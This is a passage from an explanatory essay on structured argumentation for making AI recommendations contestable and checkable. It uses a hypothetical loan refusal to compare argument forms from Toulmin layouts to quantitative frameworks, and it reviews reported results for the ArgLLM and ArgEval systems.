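# Structured Argumentation for Contestable and Checkable AI Recommendations

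## What makes a recommendation contestable and checkable

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide individual cases. Most of these systems only make recommendations, and a person then decides. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "decision tool" a misuse of language for software whose output somebody can follow or ignore. Structured argumentation is a way of building such systems so that each recommendation comes with its reasons listed separately, each linked to what it supports or opposes. A recommendation is checkable if a reader can find out whether those reasons hold. It is contestable if successfully disputing them can change the outcome.

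The idea comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that has studied formal models of argument for over three decades. For most of that time, people had to write the arguments by hand. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago et al., 2026) attributes the recent interest to language models, which can draft arguments from ordinary text for a formal procedure to evaluate.

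### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system recommends refusing her because of two missed payments in her credit history, although her income covers the repayments. A loan officer reads the recommendation and makes the decision.

An *option* is one of the decisions being compared, here approving or refusing the loan. An *argument* is a stated reason for or against an option or another argument. It *supports* whatever it is a reason for and *attacks* whatever it is a reason against. The missed payments support refusing the loan, and the income supports approving it.

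Suppose the applicant replies that she missed both payments during a short illness and has paid on time ever since. Her reply attacks the missed-payments argument. She accepts that she missed the payments but denies that this helps the bank much in predicting the future. A bank statement showing that one of the payments did arrive on time would attack the same argument differently, by showing that the claim of two missed payments is partly false.

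### Explanation, justification, check and contest

An *explanation* answers why the system produced this output. Tajouri and colleagues define it as an account of what actually happened in the decision process, given so that the recipient understands it. Their example is a credit-scoring model explained with SHAP, a method that splits a model's output into one contribution per input. The score starts at 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is over the bank's threshold, so the bank denies the loan. Even if every figure is accurate, the applicant still would not know why two defaults should add 0.3.

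That would take a *justification*, an argument that the decision is right. The bank might answer that its policy keeps people out of debts they cannot repay, and that it bases the threshold on default statistics and regulatory guidance. Scholars disagree about what a justification needs. Hénin and Le Métayer, in earlier work on contestable algorithms, tie it to an external norm such as a law or an ethical rule. Tajouri and colleagues instead require only that the recipient can reasonably accept the reasons. They acknowledge that a decision-maker could hide its real reason behind an acceptable one. For example, a company might reject job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and say that it hires locally to support the community. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of a justification unless somebody also checks whether the reasons are good.

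To *check* a recommendation is to examine whether each reason for it is true and relevant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers a formal account that shows where a reason can go wrong. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so ideally the bank would lend whenever *p(x)*, the probability of repayment given her true features *x*, exceeds a threshold *τ* that reflects how much risk it accepts. But the bank has only a trained model *p̂* and a recorded version of her features, *x̃*, so it lends if *p̂(x̃) > τ*.

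The gaps between these quantities are the places to check:

- The record *x̃* may differ from the truth *x*. One of the missed payments may belong to another customer with the same name.
- The model *p̂* may differ from the true probability *p*. It may give old missed payments too much weight.
- The features *x* may leave out something that would overrule them, such as the illness.

Comparing the credit file with bank statements will catch a wrong entry but not a badly fitted model. To check the model, Freiesleben and colleagues propose training many models by the same procedure, all good enough to deploy, and comparing their decisions on the same applicant. If 70 out of 100 refuse her and 30 approve her, one group is wrong, so at least 30 models are wrong about her. A model picked at random from the hundred therefore has an estimated 30% or higher chance of being wrong. This assumes that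 her recorded features are correct.

A *contest* is a dispute that can change the result. It differs from what the literature calls recourse, in which a refused loan applicant accepts the decision as correct and asks what she could do to be approved next time, such as earning more or borrowing less. Someone who contests a refusal argues that it was wrong when the bank made it. Definitions of contestability vary in how much they require of the system. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving the person information she can use to demand that the decision be revoked. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) uses a broader definition, under which systems are open and responsive to dispute throughout their lifecycle. A bank could meet the narrower definition by sending a letter that contains the necessary information. With structured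 arguments, the hard part is making the system take a dispute into account when someone challenges a piece of the reasoning. European data protection law already includes a right to contest certain automated decisions.

Freiesleben and colleagues show that, for three popular explanation methods, a good explanation is not enough to contest a decision successfully. Suppose an explanation reveals that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised the applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and it may well expose a real error in the model. But even if her intuition is sound, it establishes only that there is an error somewhere near her case, not necessarily in the decision about her. Most predictive models have errors somewhere, so the bank can concede the point and still refuse her.

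### Recommending first and explaining afterwards

While the applicant contests a decision from outside, the loan officer is supposed to catch mistakes from inside, a job usually called *oversight*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The paper adds that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Oversight can fail through *over-reliance*, which is following the AI when it is wrong, as when the officer signs a mistaken refusal. It can also fail through *under-reliance*, which is rejecting the AI when it is right, as when the officer distrusts the software and approves a loan that the applicant cannot repay.

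The standard design gives the officer one recommended option and then explains it, a pattern that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". The best-known criticism is Miller's (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*. Miller objects that the explanation is there to support the recommendation. The officer learns why the system favours refusing, and if they ask why it does not favour approving, they get a list of reasons against approving. They do not see that the income covers the repayments unless they look for it themselves. Miller argues that people shown a single answer fixate on it, searching for evidence that fits it and neglecting the alternatives. The proposed remedy, evaluative AI, shows evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any.

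It seems clear that recommendations influence people, including experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how pathology experts revised their own assessments after seeing AI advice. In their final answers, the experts gave the advice nearly as much weight as their own first judgment, whether or not the advice would have improved it, and time pressure increased the advice's influence. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

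In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants' decisions more accurate, but they did so by making people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. A bank using an AI with that accuracy would profit from the extra compliance, while an applicant whose case the AI got wrong would be no better off. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the experimenters had designed the study so that agreement carried no information about whether the advice was right. Systems that show people several reasons at once could have the same effect.

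Miller cites a study in which Rudolph observed anaesthesiology residents working on a case. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The residents who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. So hearing one answer early may do less harm than never seeing the case against it, and a system could still help if it kept its recommendation, provided it also showed the officer the arguments against it.

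### The case for computational argumentation

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, makes the boldest claim for formal arguments as the way to make AI contestable. It divides contestability into four requirements: the system must be able to explain itself, the person contesting must have grounds, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be capable of redress, which means revising its decision process when a challenge succeeds. A challenge can target the output for one applicant, the reasoning behind that output, or the model as a whole. Anyone can dispute a refusal that comes without an explanation, but they need to see the reasoning to dispute it.

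They also give an example of a bank whose loan model consists of three rules. An employed applicant with no career breaks counts as continuously employed; a continuously employed applicant gets the loan; anyone else does not. The model refuses an applicant who took parental leave. If the explanation only ranked her features, she would learn that career breaks counted against her. From the rules, she can see that the bank's definition of continuous employment treats parental leave as a career break, and she can challenge that definition as biased. Redress would then mean adding an exception to the rule, which would also help later applicants who took parental leave.

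Leofante and colleagues conclude that computational argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to contestable AI because it has methods for each of these requirements. They cite work on argument-based explanations, on repairing sets of rules, on dialogue protocols and on modelling the contester's side. "Ideally" is arguable, and "uniquely" is much harder to defend. Each citation concerns one component, and the paper leaves the evidence for the whole to future work. Its loan example contains no attacks or supports. The example relies entirely on three readable rules, which a customer could dispute in a plain letter.

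A formal argument structure does give the objection a defined place. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a system that recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats it. If a physician adds an argument that the patient has a contraindication, the system recalculates and may reverse its recommendation. The applicant's illness could also enter the loan case as another argument, and the procedure that produced the refusal would run again with it included. Researchers have begun to build systems of this kind with language models, and *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) cites the position paper in support of the approach.

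The proposal assumes a lot about the person contesting the recommendation. Leofante and colleagues equip the contester with a "ground generator", a method for producing acceptable grounds, but say little about where it comes from. To produce such grounds, the loan applicant must find out which two payments the bank means, notice what is wrong with them, get proof and put it in a form the system accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that applicants typically know only the data they entered themselves, and call on banks to disclose the rest and let people query the model with corrected values. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) adds that contesting often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many affected people lack. An argument structure might make the faulty reason easier to spot, but the applicant would still need to obtain evidence such as a bank statement.

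### Three tests

Vasileiou and colleagues favour argumentation but list its evaluation as an open problem. They ask, among other things, how easily people can locate and correct mistakes, whether corrections carry through the reasoning, and whether people and AI together make fewer errors than either alone. Any proposal for structured arguments should be tested on these three questions.

An experiment can test whether a reader is able to find the faulty reason in a recommendation. The experimenter could plant an error, such as a second missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name as the applicant, then give the officer the arguments and the file and see whether the officer points to that error. Rejecting the whole recommendation should not count as a pass, because an officer who distrusts every refusal would reject this one too.

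Correcting a stated reason should change the recommendation when the remaining reasons require a different one. Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing an applicant with two recorded missed payments, and the second record turns out to be wrong. Removing it need not change the recommendation, because the bank's policy may treat one missed payment as enough to refuse. But if the system still recommends refusal after every stated reason for it has been removed, those reasons did not produce the recommendation, and the applicant could not have changed it by disputing them.

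Testing whether the arguments improve decisions requires comparing four conditions: officers with the arguments, officers with a bare recommendation, officers alone, and the AI alone. The last two are needed because people working with AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone, as they did on average in a review of 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues also point out that a team's accuracy can rise because people accept more correct advice, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad, so a study needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. In lending, a bank finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Mistaken refusals like the one in the example therefore don't appear in its figures, which is a good reason to run the experiments on cases whose answers the experimenter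 already knows.

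## Choosing the form of argument

A bank that wants people to be able to dispute the reasons for its system's recommendations must first decide how to write those reasons down. The options range from a plain list to a small logical theory with rules, exceptions and priorities. More formal arguments let an applicant say more precisely what is wrong and let a computer work out what follows from the objection. But they take longer to build and can shut out objections the builder did not plan for.

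### Lists of pros and cons

In the loan case, a list would have one entry on each side. The applicant's income covers the repayments, which supports approval, and she missed two payments, which supports refusal. Anyone can write or read such a list, and the applicant can deny an entry or add one of her own.

Her illness matters only because it weakens the bank's argument from the missed payments. It isn't itself a reason to lend her money, and a list has no place for a reply to a single entry. If she puts the illness in the column for approving, it will stay there even if the bank discovers that she never missed the payments, which would make the illness irrelevant.

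### Toulmin's parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Their evidence is that he was born in Bermuda. They connect this evidence to the claim with the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject, and they can cite the nationality statutes if anyone doubts the rule. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a "presumably", and it may fail if, for example, Harry has become an American.

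The bank's argument for refusing the loan divides up in the same way:

- **Claim:** the bank should refuse the loan.
- **Datum:** the applicant missed two payments.
- **Warrant:** people who have recently missed payments generally miss more.
- **Backing:** the bank's records of past borrowers.
- **Qualifier:** presumably.
- **Rebuttal:** unless whatever caused the missed payments is over.

The illness now has a place under the rebuttal. The applicant can also see the warrant, which a list of pros and cons leaves out, and can ask whether it is true.

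How the applicant can dispute the warrant depends on its backing. Toulmin compared three warrants of the same form, which let us infer that a whale is a mammal, that a person from Bermuda is British and that a person from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. The first rests on a system of classification, the second on law and the third on statistics. If the bank's warrant rests on statistics, she can overturn it with better statistics. If the bank simply has a policy of not lending to people with missed payments, she has to argue that the policy is unfair or unlawful.

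Toulmin also distinguished a datum from the absence of a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption by itself, while his parents not being aliens only confirms it. In the loan example, the bank therefore does not have to rule out every possible excuse before it refuses, and the applicant has to bring up the illness herself.

Writing out the parts of Toulmin's layout takes a few sentences per argument. But Toulmin was writing against the idea that formal logic is a universal science of good reasoning, and his layout has no procedure for deciding which of several conflicting arguments to accept.

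### Schemes and critical questions

An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, with a list of *critical questions* that point to its usual weaknesses. The philosopher Douglas Walton did much to develop the idea, and one standard catalogue has 96 schemes. In one of them, argument from position to know, a source is in a position to know whether something is true and says that it is, so it is presumably true. The critical questions are whether the source really is in a position to know, whether it really said so, and whether it is trustworthy. A bank relies on this scheme whenever it believes a credit bureau, so a customer who doesn't know how to dispute a credit record could start with those three questions.

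Some schemes are specific to one kind of decision. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni present one for recommending treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, which they developed with a domain expert. Its general premise is that a treatment is advisable if it brings a net benefit and compares well with the alternatives it rules out. Two further premises apply this to the patient: the benefits outweigh the risks for this person, and the treatment is at least as good as any alternative that they could not have alongside it. There are three critical questions:

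1. Is the patient free of contraindications to the treatment?
2. Do the clinical guidelines contain evidence of a net benefit for this patient?
3. Is it true that no incompatible alternative offers a better balance of benefit and risk?

Answering "no" to either of the first two questions counts against the premise about benefits and risks. Answering "no" to the third counts against the comparison with other treatments, which is easy to forget when listing the pros and cons of one treatment at a time.

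Dejl and colleagues tested whether the scheme helped a language model write better arguments. Their system scored nine treatments for each of 360 invented patients, and they compared the scores with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They ran eight matched pairs of settings, with and without the scheme. Adding it increased the share of scores that fit the labels in six pairs, by up to 25 percentage points, and reduced it in the other two, at worst from 85% to 70%. The ranking of the treatments, measured separately, got worse in six of the eight pairs. The system writes its arguments about a treatment once and reuses them for every patient, so one bad argument can make many scores wrong. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the paper gives a single result for each setting. These mixed results are a reason to test a scheme on one's own cases before adopting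 it.

The role of critical questions is also in some doubt. Wyner argues in *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics* that a question does not attack an argument, although an answer to it might. This seems right for the loan. Asking whether the credit record is accurate should not reverse a refusal, but a bank statement that contradicts the record might. In *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, Becker finds schemes easy to grasp, teach and use, but not fully satisfactory as a theory.

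### Dung's argument graphs

Once people have objected and replied to each other's objections, somebody has to work out which arguments are still standing. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed how to do this while ignoring what the arguments say. An *argument graph*, which Dung calls an argumentation framework, consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. The arguments are points with no internal structure. A *semantics* is a rule for getting from the graph to the arguments that a reasonable person could accept, and Dung's rules use these definitions:

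- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The *grounded extension* of a finite graph is the result of starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add. In symbols, if *F(S)* is the set of arguments that *S* defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F(S) = S*.

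Every graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension.

Suppose the loan dispute goes through three steps:

- **A:** The bank should refuse, because she missed two payments.
- **B:** She missed them because of a short illness, which is over.
- **C:** According to her doctor's letter, the illness began after both payments were due.

C attacks B, and B attacks A, so the graph is a chain, C → B → A. Before the bank produces C, the only unattacked argument is B, so the grounded extension is {B} and A, the argument for refusing, is rejected. Once the bank produces C, C is the only unattacked argument, and it defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker. The grounded extension is now {A, C}, and C has *reinstated* A. The set {A} alone is not admissible, because A does not attack B.

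If the applicant then shows that the doctor misdated the letter, her new argument attacks C. This defends B, so A is defeated again. The example follows Dung's principle that the side with the last unanswered argument wins.

The second graph has two arguments:

- **P:** The bank should approve, because her income covers the repayments.
- **R:** The bank should refuse, because she missed two payments.

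The bank can't do both, so P and R attack each other. There are two preferred extensions, {P} and {R}, since each argument counterattacks its only attacker. The grounded extension is empty because its construction starts from unattacked arguments, and there are none here. Dung gives the same analysis of a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican.

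A system that used the grounded extension would therefore recommend nothing here. That caution is reasonable in one case, but most loan applications have arguments on both sides, and a system that made no recommendation on any of them would not help the officer. Preferred extensions would only show the officer that both positions are defensible, which they probably already knew. The applicant's illness breaks the tie. If B attacks R and nothing attacks B, the grounded extension becomes {B, P}, and the system recommends approving.

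Past decisions can also serve as arguments. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes credit-card applications by their factors, such as missed payments or insufficient income. A past case attacks a less specific one that had the opposite outcome. A new application attacks any past case with a factor the application lacks, because that case is irrelevant to it.

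In one of their examples, the bank approves a card application by default. The bank turned down a past applicant with a limited credit history, and that case attacks the default. A second applicant had a limited credit history and an insufficient income but got the card because of a long, stable employment history, and that case attacks the first one. The new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. Her application attacks the second case because she has neither the insufficient income nor the stable employment. With the second case defeated, the first still defeats the default, so the bank rejects her.

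She could challenge this result by arguing that the bank had misdescribed one of the old cases. The method's drawback is that someone has to label the factors in every past case, and each case may be a long text. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use language models to do the labelling. This worked better than giving a model all the cases in one prompt, but only when the new application had many factors.

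### Opening up the argument

The loan dispute was easy to graph because the example came with its arguments and attacks. Modgil and Prakken point out that Dung's approach is too abstract to guide anyone in choosing them. The graph also doesn't show how objections differ. A bank statement showing that one payment arrived on time and a doctor's letter about the illness would both be arrows pointing at R, although they are objections to different things.

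ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project, keeps these apart by building each argument from premises and rules. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption. The bank's argument could start from the premise that the applicant missed two payments and apply the defeasible rule that people who miss payments are poor risks. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial, describes three ways to attack such an argument:

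- *Undermining* attacks a premise. The bank statement does this.
- *Undercutting* attacks the step from premise to conclusion. The illness does this, because it is a reason to think that the rule does not apply to her.
- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion. Her income does this if it shows that she is a good risk.

The tutorial uses the same distinctions to classify Walton's critical questions. For the argument from position to know, the first two questions point to underminers, and the question about trustworthiness points to an undercutter.

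ASPIC+ also lets the builder rank arguments. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target ranks higher, whereas an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of rank. So if a bank ranked its own records above anything its customers sent in, it would block the objection based on the bank statement but not the one based on the illness.

Ranking whole arguments is difficult because the result can depend on which parts are compared. The tutorial gives the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may bar people who misbehave, but professors may not be barred. Suppose the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest of the three, and the rule about barring people who misbehave is the strongest. If the arguments are compared by their last rules, the library may bar the professor. If they are compared by their weakest links, and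 the evidence of snoring is also weak, it may not. Some researchers favour the last rule for legal questions and the weakest link for factual ones. A loan refusal involves both kinds of question, since the bank predicts whether the applicant will repay and then applies its lending policy, and the choice of method could decide the outcome.

Mistakes in the rules can be hard to spot. Suppose a builder enters the strict rule that married people are not bachelors but forgets the reverse, that bachelors are not married. The tutorial shows that, with some rankings, the system can then accept both that a man is a bachelor and that he isn't. It also gives conditions that guarantee consistency, but the builder has to know about them.

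Assumption-based argumentation is simpler. The builder writes rules, marks some statements as assumptions, and names a *contrary* for each assumption. The only way to attack an argument is to derive the contrary of one of its assumptions. In the loan example, a rule could be that the applicant is a poor risk if she missed two payments and missing payments is typical of her. The assumption is that the missed payments are typical, and its contrary is that they are exceptional. A second rule makes them exceptional if she missed them during an illness that is over. She can use that rule to attack the bank's argument.

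*A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* notes that nothing can attack an argument that rests on no assumptions. If the bank enters the missed payments as a fact, the applicant cannot use her bank statement to dispute them. To let her do so, the builder must make the record's accuracy an assumption. ASPIC+ has the same feature, because nobody can attack a premise entered as an axiom or a step that uses a strict rule. The bank in the example by Leofante and colleagues treated parental leave as a break in employment. An applicant can enter her parental leave as an exception if that definition is a defeasible rule, but not if it is a strict one. A bank could thus run a fully formal system in which applicants cannot challenge anything important, so it matters who decides which statements are open to attack.

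### Adding support and numbers

Dung's graphs have no arrows for support, so P and R above each had to include the option they favoured. A *bipolar* framework adds support as a second relation. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or *QBAF*, also gives each argument a number. Dejl and colleagues define it as a quadruple ⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, *τ*⟩. *A* is a finite set of arguments, *R*⁻ contains the pairs in which the first argument attacks the second, and *R*⁺ contains those in which the first supports the second. No pair can be in both. The function *τ* gives each argument a *base score* from 0 to 1, which is its strength before accounting for its attackers and supporters.

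With invented scores, the loan case could look like this:

| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The bank should approve the loan | The option | 0.5 |
| Her income covers the repayments | Supports approving | 0.6 |
| She missed two payments | Attacks approving | 0.8 |
| She missed them because of an illness that is over | Attacks the missed-payments argument | 0.5 |

A numerical semantics then calculates each argument's final *strength*. The income and the missed payments no longer block each other, since each only raises or lowers the option's strength. Dejl and colleagues build a separate tree of arguments for each treatment and rank the treatments by their strengths.

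An applicant can also dispute the numbers. She might accept every argument in the table but object that 0.8 is too much for two missed payments, although she would struggle to say what the right number is. Each argument is again a single sentence, so a QBAF cannot distinguish undermining from undercutting. A builder can recover some of this distinction by splitting arguments up. If "the file shows two missed payments" and "missed payments predict default" are separate entries, the bank statement can attack the first and the illness can attack the second.

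### Which form to use

The right form depends partly on what people are likely to dispute. If most complaints to a bank are about wrong entries in a credit file, a list that gives the source of each entry may be enough. If people dispute how a policy applies to unusual cases, the bank needs a form of argument that can represent exceptions.

The choice also depends on how the organisation's knowledge is already recorded. ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation suit decisions that already follow written rules, though according to the tutorial on assumption-based argumentation, argumentation is overkill for problems that involve no assumptions. Where the knowledge is in prose, as in clinical guidelines, a language model can draft the arguments, and it can produce a QBAF more easily than a consistent set of formal rules.

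The forms also combine well. Dejl and colleagues used a scheme to guide the writing of arguments for a QBAF. A bank could do the same and show its loan officers the result as a list of pros and cons, with replies indented under the entries they attack.

Whatever the form of argument, a semantics determines only what follows from the arguments it is given, not whether they are true. In an example from the assumption-based tutorial, a friend offers a walker some lasagna. The walker wants it, then thinks that they probably have no fork and that their hands are dirty, and finally that they may have a fork after all. Nothing attacks that last argument, so all of Dung's semantics accept both it and the decision to take the lasagna, whether or not there is a fork.

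A false entry in a credit file works the same way. If the second missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the bank's argument stands until someone attacks it.

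## Getting a language model to argue for and against each option

So far, we have assumed that the arguments about the loan are already written. A bank with thousands of applications would need to generate them automatically, and recent systems use a language model to do this. The model writes reasons for and against an option and gives each a number, and an ordinary program then uses the numbers to calculate whether the reasons favor the option overall. The systems differ mainly in where the reasons come from, which can be the model's memory, written guidelines, documents found by a search, or several models at once.

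### One argument on each side

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a simple version called ArgLLMs. An ArgLLM judges whether a claim is true or false. In the loan case, the claim could be that the bank should approve the application. The system works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model can answer "N/A" if it has no convincing argument to offer.
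2. It prompts the model to rate each argument from 0% to 100%, considering whether the argument is correct and how well it supports or attacks the claim. The ratings become the base scores. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at a rating from the model.
3. A fixed formula combines the base scores into a final strength for the claim.
4. The system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

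This produces a graph of three nodes, which Freedman and colleagues call depth 1. At depth 2, the system also prompts the language model for one argument supporting and one attacking each of the first two arguments, which brings the total to seven nodes.

For the loan, depth 1 might produce an argument for approval based on the applicant's income and one against it based on her missed payments. At depth 2, the model would then be asked to attack the missed-payments argument, which it could do by citing her illness. But it can cite the illness only if someone has supplied that information. Otherwise, it might write that she could have had temporary difficulties, which is true of almost anyone who misses a payment.

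Freedman and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold because it suits true-or-false questions, and did not tune it. A bank would have to set its own, because a bad loan and a mistaken refusal cost it different amounts. For decisions with more than two options, the researchers suggest generating a list of candidate answers and running the method on each.

### Arguing compared with just answering

To test ArgLLMs, Freedman and colleagues turned three sets of exam-style questions into claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. They compared four ArgLLM settings (depth 1 or 2, with a neutral or estimated score for the claim) against direct questioning and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

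Some of the results, as shares of claims judged correctly:

| Model and test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Best ArgLLM setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MedClaim | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
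| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues are a little generous in describing ArgLLMs as performing comparably with chain of thought. Across 22 combinations of model and test, the best ArgLLM setting beat both direct answers and chain of thought in six and lost to at least one of them in the other 16, even though picking the best of four settings after seeing the results favours ArgLLMs. Many of the gaps are small, however. GPT-4o's two-point gap on MedClaim amounts to ten claims out of 500, which could be chance.

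Writing more arguments did not reliably help either. With an estimated score for the claim, GPT-4o got 0.83 on MedClaim at depth 1 and 0.80 at depth 2.

Prompt wording made a larger difference. In a pilot with two models, the researchers tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for rating them. With estimated scores for the claim, average accuracy ranged from 0.591 to 0.675 across the nine pairings. The three worst pairings all used the same rating prompt. A team building such a system should therefore test its rating prompt at least as carefully as its argument-writing prompt.

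So the reason to use ArgLLMs is their repeatable calculation rather than their accuracy. Anyone can recalculate the answer from the listed arguments and their scores, so a user can change an argument or a score and see how the answer changes.

These models also all date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Better models might write better arguments, but they give better direct answers too, so we can't tell from these results whether arguing would help now. More recent studies have used newer models, though still small ones.

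### Writing the arguments once and reusing them

An ArgLLM writes its arguments from scratch for each case, so correcting a bad argument about missed payments for one applicant does nothing for the next. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, instead writes general arguments about each option in advance and then picks out the ones that apply to the case. Dejl, Williams and Toni tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma.

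The researchers started with four clinical guidelines from European, American and British bodies. They selected the relevant pages by hand, then used software and a language model to divide the text into 67 passages. The model then listed every treatment it found in the passages, 179 in all. The researchers cut this list to nine by keeping only specific single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mentioned. The nine include surgery, two radiotherapy schedules and several drugs.

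For each treatment, the model read the passages that mention it and wrote arguments for and against, each with a condition for when it applies. It also gave each argument a base score and translated the condition into a form a program can check. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a brain area that controls a vital function, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a 0-to-100 rating of how well someone can manage daily life.

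When a patient arrives, the model's only remaining task is to extract facts such as age and tumour location from the case description. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any replies to it, and calculates a strength for each treatment from the remaining arguments.

A bank could do the same with its lending policy. One general argument might be that two missed payments in the past two years count against approval, and the program would drop it for anyone with a clean record. The program could use a reply about illness only if the policy mentioned illness or somebody had added the reply. ArgEval draws on the same reasons for every applicant, but it cannot generate a new one for an unusual applicant.

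The filter can also remove an argument that should have stayed. For patients with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, ArgEval had the right argument against surgery. But the model did not infer from the tumour's location that the argument's condition was met, so the filter removed the argument and ArgEval rated surgery too highly.

### How well ArgEval did

The 360 invented patients covered every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. A language model turned each combination into a short case description. With nine treatments per patient, there were 3,240 patient-treatment pairs to judge. The oncologist-reviewed rules labelled each pair "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

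The match rate is the share of scores that fall in the right range for their label. The table compares two models answering alone, the same models using a version of ArgLLMs adapted to several treatments, and ArgEval.

| Model | Alone | ArgLLMs, four settings | ArgEval, eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.8630 | 0.8216 to 0.8617 | 0.6284 to 0.8818 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8775 | 0.8429 to 0.8676 | 0.4432 to 0.8485 |

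The best ArgEval result, 0.8818, is the highest in the study and beats the same model alone by about 61 labels out of 3,240. But only two of the 16 ArgEval settings beat their own model alone, and both used Qwen3-30B. With gpt-oss-20b, every setting did worse than the model alone, at least before the researchers corrected any arguments by hand. Dejl and colleagues attribute the wide spread in results to the reuse of arguments. Anyone adopting ArgEval would need a good set of labelled cases to find out which setting works, and many organisations do not have such a set.

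The match rate is also lenient because the score ranges overlap. "Recommended" covers scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5, so a score of 0.49 fits two of the three labels. In the settings that did best, every treatment starts at 0.5. If the ranges include their endpoints, that score fits all three labels, so a treatment that stayed at 0.5 because the filter removed all its arguments would count as correct.

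The reduction in computation is much clearer. The best ArgEval setting used about 4 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Qwen3-30B alone used about 23 million, and ArgLLMs with the same argument scheme used about 101 million. These totals exclude listing the treatments, a step the methods shared. Because ArgEval writes its arguments only once, the reduction per patient grows with the number of patients.

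The study also provides a needed update to the older results on ArgLLMs. In all eight settings, the adapted ArgLLMs had a slightly lower match rate than the model alone but ranked the treatments better. With Qwen3-30B, the ranking score (where 1 is a perfect ranking) rose from 0.9527 to as much as 0.9815. Arguing may therefore be more useful for comparing options, such as treatments for a patient, than for deciding whether a single option, such as a loan application, is good enough.

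### Finding arguments in documents

ArgEval depends on guidelines that already cover the decision. When there are none, a system can search a collection of documents and give the model whatever it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. But searches also find passages that are irrelevant, contradictory or wrong.

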